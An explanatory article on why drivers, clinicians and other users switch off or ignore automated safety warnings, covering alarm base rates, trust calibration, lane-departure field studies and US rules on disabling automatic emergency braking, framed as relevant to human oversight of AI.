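# Why users switch off automated safety assistance, and what it means for human oversight of AI

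## How safety warnings work and what it means to switch one off

Automated safety assistance is equipment or software that warns a person about a hazard, acts to prevent harm, or holds an action back until a person approves it. It is found in cars, cockpits, prescribing software, bedside monitors and AI coding tools, and people regularly disable or bypass it. Drivers turn off lane-keeping, doctors click past drug warnings, nurses silence monitors, and programmers approve an AI agent's commands without reading them. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands as it goes. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied such behaviour for decades. Much of their work is relevant to human oversight of AI, which means the ways people can understand, check, correct or stop an AI system.

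These safeguards come in three kinds. A warning, such as a chime that sounds when a car drifts over a lane line, gives information and leaves the action to the person. An automatic intervention acts by itself, as when a car brakes before its driver does. An approval step, such as the permission prompt a coding agent shows before it runs a command, halts a process until someone lets it continue.

Safety warnings also differ in who is checking whom. A lane alert warns drivers of their own possible errors, and a driver who ignores it can still look at the road. A permission prompt lets a person check the machine. A programmer who approves one without reading it may be removing the only check, and often has no other way to see what the agent is about to do.

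### Four ways to defeat a safeguard

Switching a safeguard off removes its protection against every later hazard until someone switches it on again. People can also disable a safeguard that has no off switch. Locomotives on Conrail, a US freight railroad, had a deadman pedal that the engineer had to keep pressed to stop the train from braking. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, pointed out in a 1989 letter that placing a heavy object on the pedal defeated the device, and that federal railroad regulators had reported that the practice was widespread.

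Overriding a safeguard is narrower than switching it off, because the safeguard stays on and the person dismisses one warning or reverses one intervention. For example, a doctor reads a warning that two drugs interact, decides that this patient needs both, and prescribes them. Ignoring a warning takes no decision. The person carries on when the alarm sounds, perhaps without noticing it. Approving without reading can happen only at an approval step, and it looks the same in the records as careful consent.

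A disabled system shows up in a car's settings and an override shows up in a software log, but an ignored alarm may leave no record, and an approval given without reading the request leaves a misleading one. A hospital can therefore count overrides precisely and still know little about how much attention its staff pay to warnings.

### The detection threshold and the base rate

Most warning systems compute a value, such as distance to the lane line, heart rate or the estimated chance of a collision, and warn when it crosses a threshold. Safe and dangerous situations can produce the same values, so no threshold separates them cleanly. If the designer sets the threshold so that the system warns more readily, it misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms.

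*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) describes an alarm that uses driving data to predict when a driver is about to disengage the car's assistance. At one setting, the alarm predicted 33.1% of disengagements and gave false alarms in 2.3% of uneventful stretches. At a more sensitive setting, it predicted 57.1% but gave false alarms in 10.0% of uneventful stretches.

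Medicine has the same problem. Doctors use a blood test for a marker called CEA to look for the return of bowel cancer, and they investigate further when the level passes a cut-off. In *The diagnostic accuracy of a single CEA blood test*, halving the cut-off from 5 to 2.5 micrograms per litre raised the number of tests that triggered an investigation from 157 to 1,097, out of 6,609. False alarms rose from 89 to 924, which means correct alarms rose from 68 to 173. The lower cut-off therefore added 105 correct alarms and 835 false ones. The false alarms were also unevenly distributed, and 69 people would have had more than five each at the lower cut-off.

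The hit rate (the share of hazards that trigger a warning) and the false-alarm rate (the share of safe situations that do) describe the detector. Neither answers what a user wants to know when a warning sounds, which is how likely it is to be real. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that point to a real hazard, and it depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the hazard is. With hit rate $h$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$:

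$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and a detector catches 95% of hazards but also fires in 5% of safe situations. In 100,000 situations, the detector correctly warns of 95 of the 100 hazards, but it also gives false warnings in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe situations. Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings are real. The second column of figures below shows results for the same detector when the hazard is ten times as common.

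| Per 100,000 situations | Hazard in 1 of 1,000 | Hazard in 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real warnings | 95 | 950 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,950 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 1.9% (about 1 in 54) | 16.1% (about 1 in 6) |
| Missed hazards | 5 | 50 |
| Silences that hide a hazard | about 1 in 19,000 | about 1 in 1,900 |

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it caught every hazard, the share of real warnings in the rarer case would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. To make half of the warnings real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate roughly fiftyfold, from 5% to about 0.1%.

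Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this argument to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They argued that collisions are so rare that even if a system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false. Road data fit this prediction. In a study cited in *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024), observers marked 1,873 of 2,033 forward collision alerts, about 92%, as a nuisance or as unlikely to precede a crash. The CEA test seems to show the effect of the base rate over time. At the higher cut-off, the share of alarms that were false rose from 34.5% in the first year to 94.5% in the fifth, as one would expect if recurrences become rarer.

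A small percentage can also hide how often a person hears the alarm, because many systems reassess the situation every few seconds or faster. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tests a driving advisory that uses sound to detect hazards hidden from view. When false alarms were limited to 1%, 2% and 5% of time windows, they worked out to 58, 107 and 262 per hour of hazard-free driving. The recordings contained only about six minutes of such driving, so the lowest figure is based on six alarms. Still, few drivers would put up with a device that went off even a quarter as often.

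### False alarms and nuisance alarms

A false alarm is a warning given when the condition the system is meant to detect is absent. A nuisance alarm is technically correct but useless to the person who gets it. The standard example is a lane alert during an intentional lane change. Even if the sensor detects every line crossing correctly, most of its alerts can be useless to the driver.

Fields draw this line in different places, so their published rates are hard to compare. *Flightcrew Alerting* (FAA, 2010), the US aviation regulator's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, counts an alert as false only if a failure of the alerting system or its sensor caused it. An inappropriate or unnecessary alert from a system that works as designed is a nuisance alert. By that definition, the 4,995 mistaken warnings in the worked example would be nuisance alerts, because the detector has not failed.

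Better sensors and algorithms reduce false alarms, but to reduce nuisance alarms a system needs to estimate what the person already knows or intends, which is harder to measure. Hospital research has focused more on false alarms. The review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* separates technically false alarms from technically correct ones that call for no action, and finds that most of the work on reducing alarm numbers addresses only technical correctness.

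False and nuisance alerts may feel the same to a busy user, and the FAA says that frequent alerts of either kind add to a crew's workload, reduce its confidence in the system, and may lead it to ignore a real alert. US rules therefore require that pilots have a way to suppress an alert that a fault has caused if it interferes with flying the aircraft. The guidance adds that pilots must not be able to operate this control by accident or by habitual reflex, and that pulling a circuit breaker is not an acceptable primary method. Aviation regulators thus treat a way to silence a bad warning as part of a safe design, provided that using it takes a deliberate act.

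### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The standard vocabulary for how people treat automation comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

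They place much of the responsibility for disuse on design. They hold that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often arise because whoever set the threshold did not account for the base rate. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Calling a switch-off "disuse" assumes that the automation would have helped, which is often the point in dispute.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examines why people rely on automation too much or too little. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and the agent can be a machine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for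 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit the controllers offered.

Trust can be too coarse as well as poorly calibrated. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in a system's capability, and "specificity" for how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver with specific trust might rely on lane-keeping on a clear motorway but not in snow. A driver without it might be annoyed by lane alerts and disable every assistance feature in the car, including those that work well.

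In their account, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A low rate of use therefore does not prove distrust. Trust itself depends on how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Someone can accept that a speed warning is accurate and still reject it because of its purpose, and improving the sensor will not change that person's mind.

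### Compliance and reliance

People can trust a warning system's warnings, its silence, or both. The researcher Joachim Meyer called the corresponding behaviours compliance, which is acting when warned, and reliance, which is taking no precautions when not warned. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any dependence on automation.) *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) explains that compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, while reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are safe.

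When hazards are rare, these two values differ widely. In the worked example, a warning is right 1.9% of the time and a silence more than 99.99% of the time, so a user could sensibly doubt almost every warning and still relax completely between them. But people do not judge warnings and silences so separately. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler gave students a cueing system whose "threat" cues were right 75% of the time and whose "no threat" cues were right 90% of the time. The students made no measurable use of either. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, likewise found that false alarms reduced both compliance with warnings and reliance on silence, while misses reduced only reliance.

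A driver who gets too many alerts can complain or switch them off, but a missing alert is harder to notice. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, compared the lane-detection status that 13 car models show their drivers with two other signals from the same drives. They estimate that the display reported a loss of the lane in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. When the display did not report a loss despite poor perception, and the driver was not in control of the steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when display and perception agreed.

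### When switching off makes sense

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth heeding. Suppose that every response has the same downside, $C$, and that responding to a real warning averts a harm, $H$. Heeding every warning is worthwhile on average if the positive predictive value times $H$ is greater than $C$. With 1 real warning in 54, the harm must be more than 54 times the downside of responding. A glance at the road is easily worthwhile when the harm is a crash. Hard braking in dense traffic may well not be, because it is itself dangerous. On this reasoning, a perfectly rational operator would heed all of a system's alarms or none, as Manzey and colleagues note, though many people instead respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe to be real.

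People can often take a third course and check the alarm against other information before acting. If checking is easy, even a poor warning is useful, and switching the system off stops the false alarms but also loses that benefit. However, $H$ includes only harm that the person would not have prevented unaided. If the driver has already seen the car ahead, the alert prevents no harm and still takes attention.

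People can get these quantities wrong. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists inaccurate estimates of the value of the automated and manual options among the causes of both misuse and disuse. Warnings about rare hazards are easy to misjudge because the user meets the false alarms every day and may never meet the accident. The harm may also fall on someone else, such as a patient or a pedestrian, while the user bears all of the annoyance. Knowing that someone switched off a safeguard is therefore not enough to tell whether they made a mistake or responded reasonably to a bad warning. That depends on how often the warnings were right, how burdensome they were to heed, and what other protections against the harm were in place.

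## Lane departure warning and lane-keeping assistance

Lane systems are among the safety features that drivers most often switch off, and they are also unusually well measured. For one group of cars, researchers know how often alerts occurred, what share of drivers had disabled them, and how that share changed with mileage. Researchers can use these figures to examine whether drivers were reacting to the number of alerts, their form, or their usefulness.

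### How lane systems work

Lane departure warning uses a camera behind the windscreen to find the painted lines and track the car's position between them. In General Motors cars of model year 2013, it worked above 35 mph. If the car crossed a line while the turn signal on that side was off, an icon flashed and the driver either heard three beeps from that side or felt three pulses on that side of the seat. The driver then had to correct the car's course.

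Lane-keeping assistance uses the same kind of information to bring the car back when it begins to leave its lane, either by turning the steering wheel slightly or by braking lightly on one side. A related feature, lane centering, steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of the lane. It is usually classed as a convenience feature, so leaving it unused is not the same as disabling a safeguard.

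The turn signal is the system's clearest sign of what the driver intends, so a driver who changes lanes without signalling sets off the same alert as one who is falling asleep. The General Motors cars also withheld the alert if the driver was steering quickly, braking, accelerating or cutting a curve. Such rules prevent some nuisance alarms but risk missing a drift that looks deliberate.

### The General Motors field test

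Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, followed 1,958 owners of three General Motors models (the Chevrolet Equinox, Cadillac SRX and Cadillac XTS) for about a year. Their cars sent back data, but no video, over a built-in mobile connection. The cars logged alerts even when the driver had switched the system off, so the researchers could count the warnings the driver would have received.

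The cars also had forward collision alert, which warns the driver, without braking, when the car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. Both systems were on by default and kept the driver's last setting from one trip to the next. The Equinox's non-visual warnings were always beeps. Cadillac drivers could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and they used the seat for about 90% of their driving.

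| Share of driving time with the system off | Equinox (beeps) | Cadillac (vibrating seat) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | 71% | 38% |
| Forward collision alert | 17% | 6% |

A second breakdown in the same study, which groups the cars slightly differently, shows the same pattern with somewhat lower figures: 68% and 36% for lane warning, and 16% and 2.5% for forward alerts.

Many drivers took months to decide whether to use lane warning. Over the first 10,850 miles, the share of Equinox trips with it off rose from 38% to 78%. The share rose from 20% to 38% in the Cadillac SRX and from 32% to 40% in the XTS, and then levelled off. Drivers also did little switching back and forth. In any given month, 80% of them had lane warning either always on or always off. Most people who rejected the system seem to have tried it first and then left it off.

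### What a driver meets in 10,000 miles

Lane warning may have fared so much worse than forward alerts because it alerted drivers far more often. The median car produced 37.4 lane alerts per 100 miles with lane warning on, and 1.1 imminent-collision alerts per 100 miles with forward alert on its earliest setting, which was the default and the most common choice. The table scales these rates to 10,000 miles, about the distance the median car covered during the study.

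| Over 10,000 miles | Lane alerts | Imminent-collision alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 3,740 | 110 |
| Average distance between alerts | 2.7 miles | 91 miles |
| Frequency, if driven in a year | about 10 a day | about 2 a week |
| Individual beeps, in a car that beeps | about 11,200 | 880 |

At low mileage, about a fifth of the lane alerts came with an unsignalled lane change, the standard example of a nuisance alarm, and that share grew as the cars aged. Such lane changes therefore account for perhaps 750 of the 3,740 alerts, or somewhat more. Without video, Flannagan and colleagues could not sort the rest into dangerous drifts and harmless ones, such as touching the line on a bend or moving over to pass a cyclist. But few drivers come close to an accident several times a day, so most of the remaining alerts were probably harmless too.

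Individual forward alerts were not obviously better. The car ahead was braking or stopped in only about 19% of them, the situations that matter most for preventing rear-end crashes. In nearly half, the car ahead was no longer in the path four seconds later. Drivers seem to have distinguished between these situations. They failed to brake within three seconds in 19% of cases when the car ahead was slowing, but in 81% of cases when it soon left the path.

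Yet most drivers kept forward alerts on, so a low share of useful warnings does not seem to be enough to make people switch a system off, at least when the warnings come only twice a week. The number of interruptions probably matters a lot. But forward alerts also concern a more obvious danger, and the field test cannot separate the two explanations.

Cars with lane warning off logged 48.4 silent alerts per 100 miles, 29% more than cars with it on. The reason for the difference is unclear. The drivers who would have received the most alerts may have been the ones who turned the system off, or the alerts may have taught the other drivers to signal and keep to their lane, or both. People who drove more miles per month were also more likely to have the system off, which fits the idea that annoyance builds up with exposure.

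### How much the vibrating seat explains

Flannagan and colleagues conclude that the vibrating seat makes drivers more willing to accept both systems. That is probably right, but the gap between 71% and 38% may partly reflect other differences between the two groups of drivers, because nobody assigned them to one kind of alert or the other.

In their statistical model, which adjusts for differences in how people drove, having the seat available roughly halved the odds that lane warning was off, and using it for most of the study roughly halved them again. Starting from 71%, halving the odds once gives 55% and halving them again gives 38%, which matches the observed gap.

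Only the Cadillacs had the seat, however, so the first step may reflect other differences between a Cadillac and an Equinox, or between the people who buy them. The second step compares Cadillac drivers who used the seat with those who chose beeps. The seat was the factory setting, so the drivers who chose beeps had deliberately changed it, and they may have differed in other ways too.

### Checking cars at the dealership

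The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has used a simpler method. Its researchers check the settings of cars that owners bring to dealerships for service and calculate an activation rate, the share of equipped vehicles in which a system is on.

*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino et al., 2018) found that in 2016, lane systems were on in 51% of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers. The other systems were on much more often, with front crash prevention on in 93% of the vehicles that had it and blind-spot monitoring in 99%. Owners whose lane system was off were more likely than other owners to call its warnings distracting and unnecessary.

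Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, returned to dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. This time lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles. Front crash prevention was on in 96% of the 293 vehicles whose drivers could still change it permanently, and in 93% the car was set to brake as well as warn. (Audible speed warnings did far worse, at 14%.)

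The averages hide large differences between brands:

| Brand | Vehicles | Lane system on | Main form of warning | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | Driver chooses vibration or sound | Button or menu |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | Vibration | Mostly menu |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | Vibration | Button |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | Sound | Button |
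| Kia | 41 | 56% | Sound | Button |

### Steering, vibration and the off switch

In the 2016 observations, cars that could steer back into the lane were 35% more likely to have the system on than cars that could only warn. Cox and colleagues found a bigger difference in 2023, but their sample included only 22 vehicles with warning alone. By then, 99% of the sample could steer, compared with 44% in 2016. Drivers may prefer steering because a small correction helps even if they do not react, while a beep requires them to steer back themselves.

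Not every driver wants steering assistance, though. Among the Fords, 42% had the warning on and steering assistance off, and only 35% had steering assistance on.

How well a system works also seems to affect whether drivers leave it on. An earlier IIHS study, which Cox and colleagues cite, found that the lane-keeping systems with higher activation rates intervened earlier and stopped more drifts. In Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off "annoying" safety systems, study shows*, Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, argues that a car set up to intervene sooner is more insurable but also more annoying to drive. The two views are compatible if needless interventions are the main annoyance, because a system that recognises real drifts well can intervene early without intervening often.

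**Vibration or sound.** IIHS reported in *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) that warning systems that vibrated were on in 54% of vehicles in 2016, and those that made a sound in 46%. In 2023, the combined rate was 62% for Hyundai and Kia, the two brands that relied on sound, and 76% for Ford and Honda, which used vibration. In both years, systems that vibrated were on more often, as in the General Motors test. But these differences of 8 and 14 points are much smaller than the 33-point gap between the Cadillacs and the Equinox, which is another reason to think that the seat explains only part of that gap.

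Most lane systems in the 2016 study had an off button, but drivers of the Volvo XC90 had to go through several steps in a menu to switch theirs off. Its activation rate was 86%. In 2023, systems with a menu were on in 93% of vehicles and those with a button in 81%. After allowing for brand, age, mileage and other factors, Cox and colleagues estimate that a menu made the system 15% more likely to be on.

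Mazda is an exception. Some of its cars had a button that turned the system off until the driver pressed it again, and 99% of those cars had the system on. The others had a permanent setting in a menu and a button that turned the system off for one trip, and all of them had it on. An easy off switch apparently makes little difference when drivers have no strong wish to turn the system off.

When the setting is inside a menu, a high activation rate may mean that drivers are content with the system, or that they dislike it but never found the setting. In 2016 most optional settings were still at their factory defaults, so inertia probably accounts for some of the use that these studies record. A system left on because its owner never looked for the switch still protects the car, but designers can learn little from it about whether the owner likes it.

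### How much of the rise from 51% to 87% is real

*Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (IIHS, 2024) reported that almost nine in ten drivers now keep these systems on. IIHS presented this 2023 result as a sign of better design and growing acceptance, but the figure depends heavily on which dealerships took part.

The researchers spent twice as long at each Mazda and Volvo dealership as at the others, because the earlier study had included few of those cars. The two brands with the highest activation rates therefore supplied 60% of the sample. Across the other four brands, lane systems were on in 683 of 942 vehicles, or 73%. Leaving out Mazda and Volvo cuts the increase from 36 percentage points to about 22. This is only a rough correction, because the earlier 51% came from a different mix of nine manufacturers, including some Volvos.

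Cox and colleagues therefore also compared cars with lane-keeping steering from the four brands that appear in both studies. Activation rates rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo. Mazda's rate was 100% in both studies, although the 2016 figure came from only two cars. The other brands' earlier samples were also small, with 115 Fords, 73 Volvos and 38 Hondas.

Three sets of data suggest that use of lane systems rose within a single brand, Honda. An IIHS study published in 2016 found lane warning on in about a third of 184 Hondas. *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, by Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, found the lane system on in 73 of 150 cars (49%) involved in crashes from 2017 to 2021. The IIHS figure for 2023 was 75%. The samples differ in place, model and circumstance, so the exact rate of increase means little.

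The increase was therefore probably substantial, but smaller than the headline implies. The sample also came from ten dealerships around a relatively wealthy and well-educated city, and drivers elsewhere may behave differently, so the 87% should not be read as a national rate.

### Why surveys give higher figures

Some surveys suggest that switching off is much more common. *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, by the British consumer group Which?, reports a January 2025 survey of 1,561 UK car owners, 54% of whom turned off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time. For lane-keeping the figure was 42%, and half of those who turned it off found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Narrow roads are part of the problem, since drivers often have to cross a line to get past parked cars. One owner told Which? it was frightening when the steering wheel suddenly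 moved and the car began to swerve.

The 42% is consistent with a dealership study in which 13% of lane systems were off, because the survey counts drivers who ever switch the system off, while the inspection estimates how much driving takes place without it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 drivers switch lane-keeping off on one trip in four, and the other 60 never do. In a survey, 40% would report switching it off "at least some of the time", but an inspector who checked each car after a random trip would find the system off in only 10%. The inspection figure is more useful for estimating lost protection.

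The gap between the survey and inspection figures depends on the car. In the General Motors test, the setting carried over between trips and most drivers left it alone, so a survey and an inspection would probably have given similar results. Other cars turn the system back on at every start, so drivers who don't want it have to switch it off each time, and many may do so only on certain roads. Cox and colleagues inspected only systems that keep their last setting.

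Surveys also differ in whom they count. The Australian insurer AAMI (2025) asked 2,007 drivers whether they had ever dialled down or turned off a safety feature, and 18% said yes. Of that group, 45% had done so with a lane system, which is about 8% of all drivers surveyed. Smy compares 34% of British drivers with 16% of Australian drivers for switching off automatic braking, but the 16% is a share of the 18% who had adjusted any feature, so the Australian figure is about 3% of all drivers surveyed. The AAMI sample may also include many people whose cars have few such features.

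Most of the Australians who had turned a feature down or off complained about what it was like to drive with, rather than whether it worked. Of this group, 69% gave annoyance, distraction or oversensitivity as a reason, 23% felt they did not need the feature, and only 13% said they did not trust it.

Professional drivers report similar behaviour. In a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 19% switched assistance systems off frequently and 40% occasionally, according to trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems*. Lane-keeping was again the least popular system, at 56%, against 5% for emergency braking. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) gives the 56% as the share who turn lane-keeping off, while trans.info gives it as the share who do not use it regularly. Neither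 makes clear whether the percentage is of all drivers surveyed or only of the 59% who switch something off, in which case it would be about 33% of all drivers.

Almost 80% of the German drivers considered the technology useful, but 53% felt bothered or distracted by warnings, interventions or false alarms. In addition, 32% had received no instruction, and another 45% had only had informal tips from colleagues. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, attributes much of the problem to this lack of training. Poor training may be part of the cause, but the survey does not show that trained drivers switch the systems off less often, and training would not reduce the number of needless alerts.

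Drivers may also be unreliable sources on what their cars are doing, and if they are unsure what the features do, some will misreport which ones they have turned off. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 US drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, focusing on adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Buyers of new cars rated their own understanding higher than buyers of used cars did, but both groups showed the same moderate and incomplete knowledge when tested. Fewer than one in six buyers recalled the seller telling them when the systems might not work as expected. The respondents came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so they may not represent drivers in general.

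### The crashes that disuse leaves unprevented

Nobody has counted the crashes that happened because a driver had switched a lane system off. IIHS estimates that as many as 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles are of a type that lane systems address. The potential benefit is therefore large, but the measured benefits are much smaller. Cox and colleagues cite reductions of 3% to 11% in lane-departure crashes for systems that only warn the driver. Wiacek and colleagues list two studies that found reductions of 9% and 17% for systems that can also steer.

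Those figures compare cars that have the system with cars that do not, regardless of whether the driver had left it on. Disuse therefore dilutes them. If a share $p$ of equipped cars have the system on, and it prevents a share $e$ of the relevant crashes when on, then the measured reduction is about

$$\text{measured reduction} = p \times e$$

With a measured crash reduction of 11% and half of the systems on, the reduction in cars with the system on would be about 22%. On those assumptions, the system would prevent twice as many crashes if every driver left it on. If 87% of drivers did so, the measured reduction should rise to about 19%. Researchers could test this as newer cars accumulate crash records, although they would have to allow for improvements in the systems themselves.

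The calculation assumes that drivers who switch the system off are otherwise like those who keep it on, which may be wrong. Careful drivers may switch it off because they feel they don't need the help, in which case the loss is smaller than calculated. Drivers who often drift across lines may be the most annoyed by the alerts, in which case the loss is larger, because they have the most to gain from the system.

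For forward alerts, the General Motors test did measure driver response directly. Drivers who had the alert off braked about 0.11 seconds later than those on the earliest setting, after adjustment for other factors. When the car ahead was slowing or stopped, the difference was about 0.07 seconds, or 7 feet of travel at 70 mph. The delay is small, and because drivers chose their own settings, the missing alert may not account for all of it.

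Crash recorders could eventually provide better evidence. The Hondas that Wiacek and colleagues studied stored the status of their safety systems for the five seconds before a crash. Of the 150 cars, 77 had the lane system off, while only one had automatic braking off. But the researchers did not sort the crashes by type, so the 77 include many cars in crashes that no lane system could have affected. In the 73 cars with the lane system on, the recorders showed no lane warning or steering correction before any crash. That could mean that few of these crashes began with a drift, that the system missed some drifts, or that it had already prevented the crashes it could.

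Some drift crashes would still happen even if every driver kept these systems on. According to IIHS, about a third of lane-drift crashes involve a driver who is incapacitated, for example by falling asleep or becoming ill. Such a driver may not respond to a beep or a vibrating seat, and may be unable to take over after the car has steered itself back into the lane.

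## Automatic braking and speed warnings: rules on the off switch

Carmakers have mostly decided for themselves how easily a driver can turn off a lane system, but governments have written rules about the off switch for two other safeguards. A US standard that takes effect in 2029 or later forbids carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking. European Union law requires carmakers to let drivers switch off intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or holds the car back, but the system must turn on again every time the car starts.

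Automatic braking rarely interrupts anyone and prevents many crashes. Speed assistance can interrupt a driver several times in one trip, and it often uses the wrong speed limit. This largely explains why the rules on switching off the two systems differ, but both rules have serious critics.

### From warning to braking

Automatic emergency braking tracks the road ahead with a camera, radar or both, and uses distance and closing speed to calculate whether a crash may be imminent. If so, it warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does not react, it applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, it increases the braking force.

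The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), treats the warning and both kinds of braking as one system. In a reply to carmakers who had petitioned against its rule, NHTSA (2024) said they could decide when the warning comes, provided it does not come after the braking. Most of these warning sounds last one or two seconds.

Cox and colleagues cite a series of studies in which a warning combined with automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by up to half, a much larger effect than lane warnings have had on lane-departure crashes. NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, cites an estimate that versions able to detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. Rear-end crashes involving light vehicles led to 1,798 deaths and about 574,000 injuries in the US in 2019.

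Few drivers turn automatic braking off, and many can no longer do so permanently. By the 2023 dealership study, participating carmakers had mostly removed the option or made the system turn back on at each start. Among the vehicles in which it could still stay off, the Ford F-150 pickup had an unusually high rate, with the system off in 14% of cases. Ford kept the option because owners may mount equipment such as a snowplough on the front bumper, so some of those drivers may have had a good reason to turn it off.

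### Phantom braking

Sometimes the car brakes when there is nothing to hit, which drivers call phantom braking. A driver can ignore a mistaken beep, but mistaken braking slows the car anyway and may surprise whoever is following. A false alarm is therefore much worse when the car brakes than when it only gives a warning, so designers have reason to make automatic braking wait until a crash looks nearly certain.

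Even so, rear-end crashes are so rare that false braking can outnumber them. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year and have about 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes, or about one per 1.5 million miles. A car that braked for nothing once in 150,000 miles, which is more than ten years of typical driving, would brake falsely about ten times for every such crash. The real ratio of useful to false braking is probably better, because the system also brakes during close calls that never become crashes. But an owner could easily experience one false braking event and never a useful one.

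According to comments that NHTSA received from a suppliers' association, some objects and structures predictably trigger automatic braking, and drivers of many existing cars can disable the system when that happens. Carmakers also named misaligned sensors and the overhanging end of a kayak on the roof as triggers. Concern about erratic braking can lead developers to switch the function off themselves, as Uber did in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

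There are few good figures on how often false braking happens. The US car dealers' association told NHTSA that it was a major source of complaints, and that only 59% of respondents in a Consumer Reports survey were satisfied with their automatic braking. People may be dissatisfied for other reasons, so the survey doesn't show how common false braking is. The US standard includes two track tests in which the car must not brake unnecessarily, but two tests cannot cover every situation on the road.

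### What FMVSS 127 permits

The standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), covers new cars, pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds. On a test track, they must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimates that each year the rule will save at least 362 lives, prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries, and cost $354 million.

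It does not ban every way of turning the brakes' automation off, as the table shows.

| Situation | What the standard allows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | No control whose sole purpose is to turn automatic braking off |
| Towing, or use of another function that interferes with automatic braking | A control such as "tow mode" may turn it off as a side effect |
| A malfunction, or equipment that blocks the sensors | The car may turn it off automatically |
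| Low-range four-wheel drive, for slow off-road driving | It may stay off after a restart |
| Vehicles owned by police forces | A dedicated on-off control |

Automatic braking must come back on each time the driver starts the car, except in low-range four-wheel drive. A warning lamp must also light up when the car has reduced or disabled the function.

Police get an off switch because officers sometimes ram a suspect's car to stop it or drive in tight formation as an escort. Fire engines and ambulances get no such exception, though NHTSA notes that their owners may modify them. Federal law bars carmakers, dealers, rental companies and repair shops from knowingly disabling required safety equipment, so NHTSA had to write a further exemption to let repair shops fit the switches for police.

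### Objections and replies

Carmakers and their trade associations wanted a switch for everyone. Many of their arguments concerned unusual driving. Sudden braking could make a vehicle jack-knife if it was towing a trailer without its own brakes. Drivers deliberately come close to other vehicles or people on a racetrack, in a parade or behind a cycling race. Hyundai's US technical centre added that a manual switch would cover situations nobody had thought of yet.

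NHTSA replied that it expects a well-designed system to detect a trailer or a roof-mounted kayak and deactivate automatically. A car built for public roads must meet road standards even if its owner sometimes takes it to a track, but carmakers can still build racing cars that are not for road use.

That answer works well for towing, where the car can detect an electrical connection, but less well for phantom braking. If the system could recognise the kayak as a kayak, it would not brake for it, and the car may be unable to tell when its sensors are misreading a situation. A driver who knows that the same steel structure triggers the brakes every morning has information that the system lacks.

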